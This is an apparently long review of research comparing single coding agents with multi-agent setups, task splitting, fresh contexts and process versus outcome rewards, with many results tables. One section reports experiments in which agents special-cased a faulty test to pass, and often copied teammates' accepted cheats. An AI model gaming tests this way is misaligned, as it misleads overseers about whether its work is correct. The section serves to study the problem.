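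Other experiments also show agents doing worse on later steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial multi-step tasks. A curve with a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, yet in long runs the accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In one task, which required following a chain of links one lookup at a time, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67% of the time with eight links but only 27% with sixteen. A constant failure rate would predict 45% with sixteen.

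One reason may be that a model's earlier mistakes stay in its context and lead to more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Gemma3 12B could keep going longer when it saw only its most recent turns. Majority voting helped very little there, and telling models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. But when Mittal shortened the history, success fell faster as tasks got longer. The results may differ because each step in the first experiment depended only on the latest state, so the older turns contributed little except mistakes. Mittal suspects that the shortened history also removed reasoning the model still relied on. A fresh context is likely to help if someone can state briefly and correctly what the next step needs, and to hurt if not.

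### When agents make the same mistake

Voting and retries both rely on errors being independent. Companies that sell such systems sometimes just assume that they are. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) justify the assumption by using different random seeds and sampling settings for each attempt. That may work for slips in calculation, but a different seed won't restore a remark about refunds that the instruction left out.

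Suppose that, in the earlier example, half of the 1% error rate comes from faulty instructions, which every attempt at that step follows, and the other half from independent slips. One attempt per step still has a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps correctly, but a majority vote of three now has about a 60% chance instead of 97%, because voting corrects only the slips. A checker that works from the same faulty instructions also misses the errors they cause.

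Agents can also pick up mistakes from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In team conditions, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled accepted or rejected. The rates below come from several of the experiments, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

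| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest submissions | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

A majority vote can lose its benefit when agents copy each other's cheats. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time and work separately, cheats form a majority in only 1.4% of cases. If the other two see the first agent's submission after the system has accepted it, and copy a cheat 94% of the time, cheats form a majority in at least 7% of cases, which is no better than trusting the first agent alone.

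Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. In teams whose shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

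Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat, but 82% did so if the system had already accepted the cheat. Separating contexts also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, close to the 32% for agents that had not seen one.

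Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that no honest program could pass, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often models cheat in ordinary projects. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The comparisons between conditions are still convincing, because the same model behaved so differently when only the label changed. One advantage of factored cognition is that an isolated worker can't copy another worker's bad idea.

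### Errors that belong to no single part

Isolating the agents can add errors when their parts have to agree on something. Suppose the order file records a time as well as a date, and the shop is in New York. One agent writes `read_orders`, which has to return each order's date and time. The agent converts the times to UTC, the international standard, as programmers often do. Another agent writes `revenue_by_month`, which adds up the orders by month, and assumes the times are local. An order placed in New York at 9 p.m. on 31 March is recorded as 1 a.m. on 1 April in UTC. The tool counts it in April, and the March total comes out too low.

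Both functions meet their specifications and pass their own tests, so rewriting either one, or taking a majority vote over a hundred versions, may not remove the error. A single agent writing both functions could still make the mistake, but it would have `read_orders` in its context while it wrote `revenue_by_month`.

How fast such errors build up depends on how many pairs of parts have to agree. If 20 parts form a chain, with each part connected only to the next, there are 19 connections. If each connection has a 2% chance of a mismatch, all the parts fit together 68% of the time. If every part depends on every other, there are 190 connections and the chance falls to about 2%. Real programs lie between the two, so before splitting a task it helps to know where its connections are sparse.

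### Where a task can be cut

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition by treating an agent's work as a graph in which each action is a point. An arrow runs from an earlier action to a later one if deleting the earlier action from the context would make the later one noticeably worse. An arrow is a bridge edge if removing it splits the graph into two pieces.

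For example, an agent might spend ten steps finding out which date library the shop's server has, when the rest of the work needs only the library's name. A subagent could do those ten steps, because the arrow that carries the name is a bridge edge. The choice of time zone is harder to separate, because `read_orders` and `revenue_by_month` both depend on it, and the final test depends on both functions. Removing any one of these arrows leaves everything connected through the others, so there is no single arrow where the task can be split cleanly.

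Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a task graph at a bridge edge, the only link between two parts of the graph, never increases the total context, which counts every earlier step again each time the agent takes a new one. If each step adds one unit, an undivided run of 100 steps totals 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 units. Two agents with 50 steps each total 1,225 apiece. If the second agent needs one result from the first throughout its work, that adds 50, for a total of 2,500. The proof doesn't address correctness, and it assumes that someone already knows the whole graph and cuts it correctly, and that the harness doesn't compress the history.

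In practice, an agent has to guess where the bridges are before it has done the work. Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge and lets agents look up each other's results when needed. They compared it with a single agent and with three earlier methods that split tasks more freely. All of them ran on the Codex harness, and the multi-agent methods could use at most four agents. The benchmarks were Terminal Bench (command-line tasks), NL2Repo (building a whole code repository from a written description), Deep Research Bench II (writing research reports), and AgentIF-OneDay (everyday office-style tasks).

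| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Three earlier splitting methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
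| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

The earlier methods scored below the single agent in all 12 comparisons on the two coding benchmarks, but above it in 9 of 12 on the other two. SAIGE did clearly better than the single agent on research and everyday tasks but roughly matched it on code, so in this study careful splitting avoided the earlier methods' losses on code without producing a clear gain.

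The pattern holds for both models, which makes it fairly convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Yuan and colleagues concluded that coding tasks have fewer bridge edges by examining the runs afterwards, and they measured how well the methods predicted bridges only on AgentIF-OneDay. Splitting also increased the number of output tokens in some cases. On the research benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced 20 million output tokens with SAIGE and 7 million as a single agent, so a single agent with the larger token budget might have closed part of the gap.

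Splitting a task in the wrong place seems to be worse than missing a good place to split it. On AgentIF-OneDay, a method's score relative to its token use depended more on how many of its splits were real bridges than on how many bridges it found. After a false split, a subagent may wait for information that never arrives. The everyday tasks averaged 2.8 bridge edges, enough for three or four parts. Raising the limit from four agents to six lowered SAIGE's score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled its input tokens. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the score.

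### What it costs to repeat one part

Checking each step saves tokens only if a failed step can be redone alone. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this saving with GPT-4 on two tasks: diagnosing why a payment service had crashed on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and fixing three bugs in two Python files. The researchers simulated a failure partway through and counted the tokens needed to recover.

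| Arrangement | Kubernetes: normal run | Kubernetes: recovery | Debugging: normal run | Debugging: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided prompt | 904 | 904 | 703 | 703 |
| Fixed sequence of subtasks | 2,553 | 1,632 | 2,181 | 933 |
| Subtasks governed by code | 2,716 | 436 | 2,225 | 460 |

Recovering from a failure took more work with a fixed split than with no split. When the third of the five Kubernetes subtasks failed, the fixed-split system reran the third, fourth and fifth. In the version governed by code, ordinary software checked the format of each result before passing it on, so the later subtasks never received the bad result and only the third had to run again.

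But with either kind of split, normal runs used about three times as many tokens, because each job took four or five model calls instead of one. The earlier estimate of 1% extra work leaves this overhead out. On the Kubernetes job, the code-governed version uses 1,812 more tokens on a normal run and saves 468 on each recovery, so it saves tokens overall only if a run fails about four times. When the researchers didn't interfere, only 2 of 100 Kubernetes subtasks produced badly formatted output, and all three arrangements found the right answer every time. Asthana and colleagues expect splitting to save tokens overall when failures are more common or when starting over means rereading a large amount of material. An agent several hours into a large codebase is closer to that situation than a 904-token prompt is.

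## Do subagents write better programs than a single agent?

Two companies that build agents gave seemingly opposite answers within a day of each other in June 2025. Writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that most people shouldn't build systems in which several agents collaborate. He based this on two principles, that agents need to share context and that every action carries implicit decisions, for example about style or edge cases. The choice of time zone in the order tool is one such decision. Agents that work in parallel make these decisions separately, and the results often conflict.

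Yan's example was a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. As harryfloyd retells it in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, two agents that couldn't see each other's work produced parts that didn't match, even when both were given the full task. This fits the second principle, because an agent that knows the task still doesn't know what another agent is deciding.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published the next day, reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the search among subagents and got the right answers, while the single agent ran slow, sequential searches and failed. This task is close to ideal for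 splitting because each company's board can be looked up independently.

Anthropic doesn't report giving the two systems equal budgets, though. In its data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. It also wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does, so the two posts disagree less about code than their titles suggest.

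### Random tasks at equal time and equal cost

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured the effect of subagents on whole programs. They ran Codex as a single agent with the ordinary task prompt, then compared this with a setup where an added sentence allowed the agent to delegate independent parts when useful. The agent decided how many subagents to start and how to divide the work.

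Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten at each of three difficulty levels. On ProgramBench, an agent can run any input through the reference program it is rebuilding and compare the output with its own program's. NL2Repo provides only a written specification of a Python library. Both benchmarks use hidden tests, so the agent has to judge when it has finished. They saved each agent's files every five minutes, ran the hidden tests on every saved copy, and calculated the cost of every model request. This let them compare the setups after the same time or the same spending, as well as at the end.

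Scores in the table are the average percentage of hidden tests passed. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol are successors to GPT-5.6 Sol, and their costs are calculated using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

| Benchmark and model | Final score, single agent | Final score, with subagents | Cost, single agent | Cost, with subagents | Score after $3, single agent | Score after $3, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
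| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 | $11.56 | 67.1 | 31.5 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 | 67.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 | 67.9 | 39.9 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 | 76.0 | 1.0 |

Subagents raised the final score by about 1 to 5 points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat them. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, the single agent scored higher at every budget up to about $23.

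The gain from subagents is probably real, but it is small, and some of it may be luck. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differ by about 7 points on average. Averaging over 30 tasks reduces the chance variation to no less than 7/√30, or about 1.3 points, which is roughly the size of the gains with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Sol, one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0 and the team 87.7, contributes 2.5 of the 4.7 points gained, and the median gain is only 1.5. On NL2Repo, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 8.4. The two full sets of GPT-5.6 Sol runs on ProgramBench provide better evidence. Averaged over both, subagents were ahead on 22 tasks and behind on 8, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

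Subagents saved time on NL2Repo. After five minutes, programs scored 47.2 with subagents and 16.9 without, and the average run took 19 minutes instead of 27. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so a module can pass as soon as a subagent has written it. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so nothing passes until the file that connects the modules exists. The main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes when it had subagents to manage and 9.0 minutes when it didn't, so subagents gave no early lead on ProgramBench.

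When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tokens cost about a twentieth as much, it scored lower than the single agent on both benchmarks. Delegating also cost more on NL2Repo. The Luna subagents accounted for only 3% of the cost there, but the main agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as an agent working by itself, presumably because it had to brief the subagents and deal with their reports.

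### Checks that a single agent skips

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more on hard tasks than on the rest. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues studied 16 of the benchmark's 18 hard tasks, starting with how a single agent decides to stop. They read 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's single-agent runs by hand. Each run ended right after the agent's own check passed, even though many hidden tests still failed.

The checks were often too narrow. On skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program on a database it could connect to. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, the agent's program printed error messages to standard output instead of standard error. The agent missed this because it merged the two streams before comparing its program's output with the reference program's. The mistake caused between 56 and 75 hidden tests to fail.

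If subagents help because they check more, a single agent that checks more should improve too. Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding a short instruction, which they call the probe sentence. It tells the agent to run the reference program with all its commands, options and input formats and record the results before writing any code, then check each recorded behaviour before finishing. The table shows the average gain in points over a plain single agent, with the median in brackets.

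| Model | Score, single agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the probe sentence | Extra cost of subagents | Extra cost of the probe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | 8.8 (4.9) | 6.7 (1.3) | 275% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | 6.0 (6.7) | 0.8 (2.5) | 291% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | 2.8 (3.1) | −1.5 (−0.8) | 176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence recovered 6.7 of the 8.8 points for much less money. On atlas, a tool for managing database structures, it raised the score from 47% to 75%, close to the 77% that the agent reached with subagents. But the entire average gain came from five tasks, and the other ten scored tasks had a slightly negative net change. The sentence seems to help a lot when the agent would otherwise overlook something big, and not much in other cases.

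What the subagents did helps explain why a prompt could replace most of them. In one full set of runs on the 30 random ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents, and only two of them wrote any code for the program itself. The rest mostly tried out the reference program and reported back. This was in effect one programmer with a group of testers, so we can learn little from these runs about whether agents should divide up the writing. GPT-6.1 Sol did divide it up, and on four hard tasks its subagents wrote between 42% and 72% of the final lines.

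GPT-6.1 Sol also worked for 67 minutes on average before it stopped by itself, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gain from subagents shrinks as single agents get better at checking their own work. The average gain falls from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points, but the pattern is less clear in individual tasks. On quinn, a networking library, one of GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote code that made every client call wait 30 seconds, which helped put the team 28.4 points behind the single agent. Without quinn, the average gain falls only from 8.1 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.9 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

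Most of the decline comes from the six hard tasks outside the original random sample, where the average gain from subagents fell from 15.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.9 with GPT-6.1 Sol. These include atlas, gittype and skeema, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped far too early. GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have largely overcome that weakness. On the ten hard tasks in the original sample, the median gain rose with each generation, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points, so the decline doesn't show that newer models need subagents less in general.

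The probe sentence also needs a reference program, which most software projects don't have. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, Lyu and colleagues instead told GPT-5.6 Sol to check every example in the specification, and it scored lower on all four than it did without that instruction. Even with a reference program, the probe sentence didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol in dsh, a different harness.

Access to real tests helped more than extra agents in one experiment. On sqlparse, an NL2Repo task, Lyu and colleagues gave the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored them on the other 368. Without the visible tests, the single agent averaged 71.5 and the multi-agent setup 82.0. With them, the single agent scored 86.7 and the two multi-agent runs scored 86.1 and 87.0. This is only one task, but it suggests that the extra agents had been making up for missing feedback.

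### Starting again with an empty conversation

A subagent also starts without a long history of its own. To see whether this matters, Lyu and colleagues ran agents on three hard ProgramBench tasks and told them to continue whenever they stopped. The tasks were delta, which displays the differences between files, lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets, and solar, a compiler for the language Solidity. The single agent could work for up to 20 hours. The multi-agent setup cost several times as much per hour, so it normally had 4 hours. It also had a new prompt, which told the main agent to use up to 20 subagents "aggressively" and give each its own module. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

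| Task | Single agent: time and cost | Score | Multi-agent: time and cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 20 hours, $260 | 75.2 | 8.5 hours, $1,201 | 91.5 |
| lightningcss | 18.2 hours, $435 | 77.1 | 4 hours, $269 | 77.7 |
| solar | 8.4 hours, $128 | 66.4 | 4 hours, $73 | 46.0 |

On delta, the multi-agent run was also ahead at equal cost, 84.0 to 75.2 at $260. This was an exception to the pattern on the random tasks. Lyu and colleagues chose delta partly because subagents had already helped more there than on any other task.

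The single agents improved quickly at first and then slowed. After 8 to 12 hours, Lyu and colleagues copied the code and continued from it in two ways. One run resumed the old conversation, which Codex compacted when it grew too long. The other started a new, empty conversation every three hours. They compared the two approaches on all three tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The fresh sessions were ahead of the agent that kept its conversation over the first hour in all six comparisons, though with GPT-5.6 Sol the lead was only 0.3 to 0.7 points. By the end, their scores were close in five of the six. The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol, where the two series of fresh sessions had reached 91.7 and 89.3, while the agent that kept its conversation was at 82.5 for the same total cost. A multi-agent run that started from nothing was at 90.1, so clearing one agent's conversation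 worked about as well there as using a team.

The logs show that the old conversation held the agent back by keeping it on one minor problem. The agent's notes listed only syntax highlighting (the colouring of program text) as unsolved. Over the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program were about highlighting, which accounted for only one of the 173 failing hidden tests. In the two fresh sessions, the agent reread the notes and the manual, tried 37 and 22 features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests within the first hour.

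A fresh session still receives the full task and all the code, so this is not evidence for factored cognition.

### Modules, and breaks between them

With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, every single-agent run, whether resumed or restarted in a fresh session, remained 5.5 to 8.7 points below the multi-agent run at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues think the structure of the code may explain the difference. The single agent had put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the multi-agent program had 22 files, the largest of which held 12% of the lines. The gap was small or reversed where the single agent divided its code into modules, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on lightningcss and solar.

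The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the other two, because Lyu and colleagues observed the structure but did not vary it directly. Their closest test was a control on delta. A single agent received the multi-agent prompt, including the instruction to split the program into modules, but had no subagents. It averaged 57.6 after four hours. An ordinary single agent averaged 54.1 and the multi-agent setup averaged 67.9, so the instruction accounts for at most 3.5 points of the 13.8-point gap between the two.

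The shorter runs don't offer much support either. Across 20 tasks, the gain from subagents was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how many more files the multi-agent program had. Differences in testing seem at least as plausible a reason for the multi-agent run's lead on delta as the number of files. Within an hour, the multi-agent run had compared 74 of the program's 85 features with the reference program, while the single agent had compared 31.

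In the multi-agent solar run, the main agent added a check to the program that rejected any string followed by a line break, and every import line contains such a string. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, but they all used one-line programs and so could not reveal the problem. This change and a second faulty check broke 160 tests within half an hour, and 157 of those still failed at the end. Two later multi-agent runs on solar also finished below the single agent, mostly because of tests they had never passed, so the breaks explain only part of the low score.

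Subagents hadn't written those checks, and a single agent can make the same mistake. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 of the 22 breaks they could explain in multi-agent runs, and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs, to a change in code that every input passes through. But the multi-agent runs broke more often and more severely. Two of 30 ended with a program that wouldn't build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

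The extra run on lua, a programming language interpreter, is a clearer example of an error that belongs to no single part. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two libraries needed access to the core's call stack, which records the functions currently running, but no agent had the job of providing it. The team's program failed 76 tests that the single agent's program passed, 69 of them because of this omission. Overall, the single agent's program passed 94.5% of the tests and the team's passed 90.1%, though the single agent had four hours and the team had two.

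### Other agents and other kinds of task

Lyu and colleagues repeated parts of the study in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, using one run per setup and task. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7 to 95.5 at 3.1 times the cost, and three hard tasks account for all of the gain. On ten NL2Repo tasks, subagents lowered the average from 94.4 to 90.5 because the main agent left out two helper functions that one task's hidden tests import. In longer runs on solar, Opus 5.5 reached 91.5 with subagents and 81.3 without, the opposite of GPT-5.6 Sol's result. With single runs, it is hard to know how much of this difference comes from the model. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 were allowed to delegate on delta and solar but never did.

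In a larger study covering more kinds of task, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks with and without subagents, for a total of 2,124 runs. Subagents helped most on long tasks, while on more limited ones they often made little difference or lowered the results. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' ProgramBench results, where the gain was concentrated on hard tasks. Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as runs with a single agent.

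Fixing a reported issue in an existing repository usually means changing a few lines in one place, so there is little to divide among subagents. There is also little direct evidence on such tasks. Bernstein's developers tested their tool for coordinating coding agents in a pilot with 25 issues and found a small advantage over a single agent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They recommend the tool for other reasons, such as working unattended and checking results, and advise against using it for a two-minute fix.

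Findings also differ on where subagents help most. Samway and colleagues (2026), whose work Lyu and colleagues discuss, built their own team of agents and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. They too found that a prompt could give a single agent part of the team's gain. But their largest gains were on easy tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that they designed the team themselves, whereas Codex and Claude Code let the main agent decide how much to delegate. On easier tasks, Opus 5.5 often started no subagents or only one or two.

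The number of tokens each system uses also matters. Anthropic's research system beat a single agent, but probably used several times as many tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), also cited by Lyu and colleagues, gave both kinds of system the same number of thinking tokens on multi-step reasoning questions, and the single agent did better. With code, it also matters where the task is split, because agents have to make compatible edits. Yuan and colleagues' careful splitting avoided the losses of cruder methods but only roughly matched a single agent. Xu Yang and colleagues (2026) split repository tasks along the dependencies in the code and, according to Lyu and colleagues, got better results for the cost than Claude Code's agent teams. That study compared ways of splitting, so it doesn't show that either beats a single agent.

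### What practitioners advise now

Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against having many agents write code in parallel, but he now recommends having one agent write the code while others review it or give advice. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it starts without the coding agent's context. Yan thinks this is partly because models make worse decisions in long contexts, and partly because a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions can question the coding agent's assumptions.

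These reasons resemble two of the mechanisms Lyu and colleagues examined, additional checking and a fresh context. But the figures come from the company that sells the product, and Yan doesn't say how many of the bugs Devin would have found if just told to keep checking. He also points out that the most famous projects with many agents, such as the C compiler, had a simple way to verify success, which most real software lacks.

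Cognition also lets a "manager" Devin give parts of a larger task to other Devins. Yan reports that the managers tended to give overly detailed instructions even when they didn't know the code well, and that they wrongly assumed the other agents could see what they saw. The other agents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team unless Cognition's developers worked specifically on getting them to. He attributes this to models getting little practice at such communication in training. If he is right, comparisons that use current models may underestimate what agents trained to work together could do.

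Anthropic's advice on subagents depends on their purpose. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends them for side tasks in a long session, such as finding out how an existing service handles logins. *Building multi-agent systems* warns that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies to fold many of their subagents back into the main agent. In several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded specialised instructions only when needed often gave better results than a group of subagents, and often at a lower cost per task. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), one customer found the single agent roughly twice as fast as its multi-agent setup.

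Anthropic would still use subagents when an overloaded context measurably hurts a single agent's performance, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. The October advice is based on business agents, which often have a separate subagent for each department or type of problem, so it is only indirect evidence about building large programs.

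Neubig had already argued for a single coding agent in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, when GPT-4o was still a leading model. Drawing on his work on the open-source agent OpenHands, he argued that fixed roles work well only when the problem fits them. For example, an agent whose job is to verify a repair may need to search for the fault again, but another agent has the search tools. Neubig would still use separate agents when one of them has access to privileged information, or when they act for different people.

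The strongest argument for subagents may be speed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that as tasks get longer, the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore. In Lyu and colleagues' long runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent took 20 to 47 hours to spend as much as the multi-agent setup spent in four. At equal spending, the multi-agent program was 10.3 points ahead on delta and 1.4 ahead on lightningcss, but 6.7 behind on solar. Even on solar, it led 85.4 to 73.0 after four hours, so subagents would have been the better choice for someone who needed the compiler that day.

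## Does rewarding intermediate steps produce better code than rewarding passing tests?

The comparisons so far changed only the prompt or the harness. Developers can also train the model itself, rewarding it for passing tests or for taking good intermediate steps. On code, the measured advantage of rewarding steps is small. In the most direct comparison, step rewards raised success rates by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points over outcome rewards alone. The argument for judging steps is stronger when a program's tests are incomplete or the agent can influence them.

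### The argument for supervising process

Ought argued for process supervision in 2022, partly because some tasks have no outcome to reward within a useful time. Training a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts would take decades, but a person can judge today whether each step of a forecast makes sense. Software design has a milder version of this problem, since a flaw may only matter when someone has to change the program years later. Ought also argued that a model can't learn to game an outcome measure that plays no part in its training. People already trust some things because of how they were made. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

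Both reasons depend on the factored cognition hypothesis, because somebody has to divide the task into self-contained pieces before anyone can demonstrate or rate them. The ratings also fail when a piece depends on something the rater can't see, such as the remark about refunds.

Ought also conceded that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric, and noted that end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. A developer can start with a meaningful division of the task and then adjust every part to improve the final result. The score rises, but the parts gradually stop doing what their names suggest. This happened on a small scale with Zenkner and colleagues' decomposer, whose intermediate lists became partly a private signal to the next model.

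Ought hoped that process-based systems could resist this pressure by rejecting any change that makes a part's role less clear. A reader of Ought's Alignment Forum post asked why anyone running such a system would add that rule when they could score higher without it. The reader thought parts were more likely to stay separate because developers can easily reuse them. This seems more plausible, but it gives developers a reason to keep parts separate only where reuse is worthwhile.

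### How to build a process reward model

Developers of a process reward model first have to decide where each step ends. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. both split maths solutions at line breaks.

Each step then needs a label. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that is wrong or that must be undone to reach the correct solution. They counted the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 labels covered 75,000 solutions. To avoid wasting labellers' time, Lightman's team mostly chose wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

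Labels can also come from rollouts, in which a model finishes the work several times from a given point. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight rollouts per step and labels a step positive if the success rate after it is at least 90% of the rate before it. Suppose six of eight attempts at the order tool succeed when they start just before `check_order`, and three of eight succeed when they start just after it. The ratio is 0.5, so the step is labeled 0.

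A rollout label measures whether the work can still succeed, so a faulty step can get a good label. For example, a model may write a faulty `check_order`, notice the fault later and rewrite it. Gan and colleagues therefore had a second model judge each step, and kept only attempts where its judgments agreed with all the rollout labels.

Training uses an ordinary prediction loss. If yₜ is the label of step t (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and pₜ is the model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, the loss for one solution is

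L = −Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)].

For a faulty step, an estimate of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while an estimate of 0.2 adds 0.22. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss.

The finished model can rank complete solutions, choose an agent's next action, or supply rewards in reinforcement learning. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Outcome supervision then makes everything in an above-average attempt more likely, including its mistakes. With step rewards, the software can make the comparison separately at each step:

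Aᵢₜ = (Rᵢ + pᵢₜ − μₜ) / σₜ.

Here Rᵢ is the outcome reward of attempt i, pᵢₜ is the score of its step t, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of Rᵢ + pᵢₜ at that step over all the attempts. The result, called the advantage, affects only the text of that step. This works best if step t has the same purpose in every attempt. A coding agent may read a file as its seventh action in one attempt and run the tests as its seventh in another, so comparing their scores is a poor way to judge either action.

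### The experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it trained on complete solutions written by people. They then added reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each problem and, in a further experiment, to guide the training as well. The last column gives the share of right answers that rested on at least one wrong step.

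| How the system used reward models | Feedback | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Not at all | Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| To choose a solution | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| To choose a solution | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| To train the model and choose a solution | Outcome | 13.8% | 5.5% |
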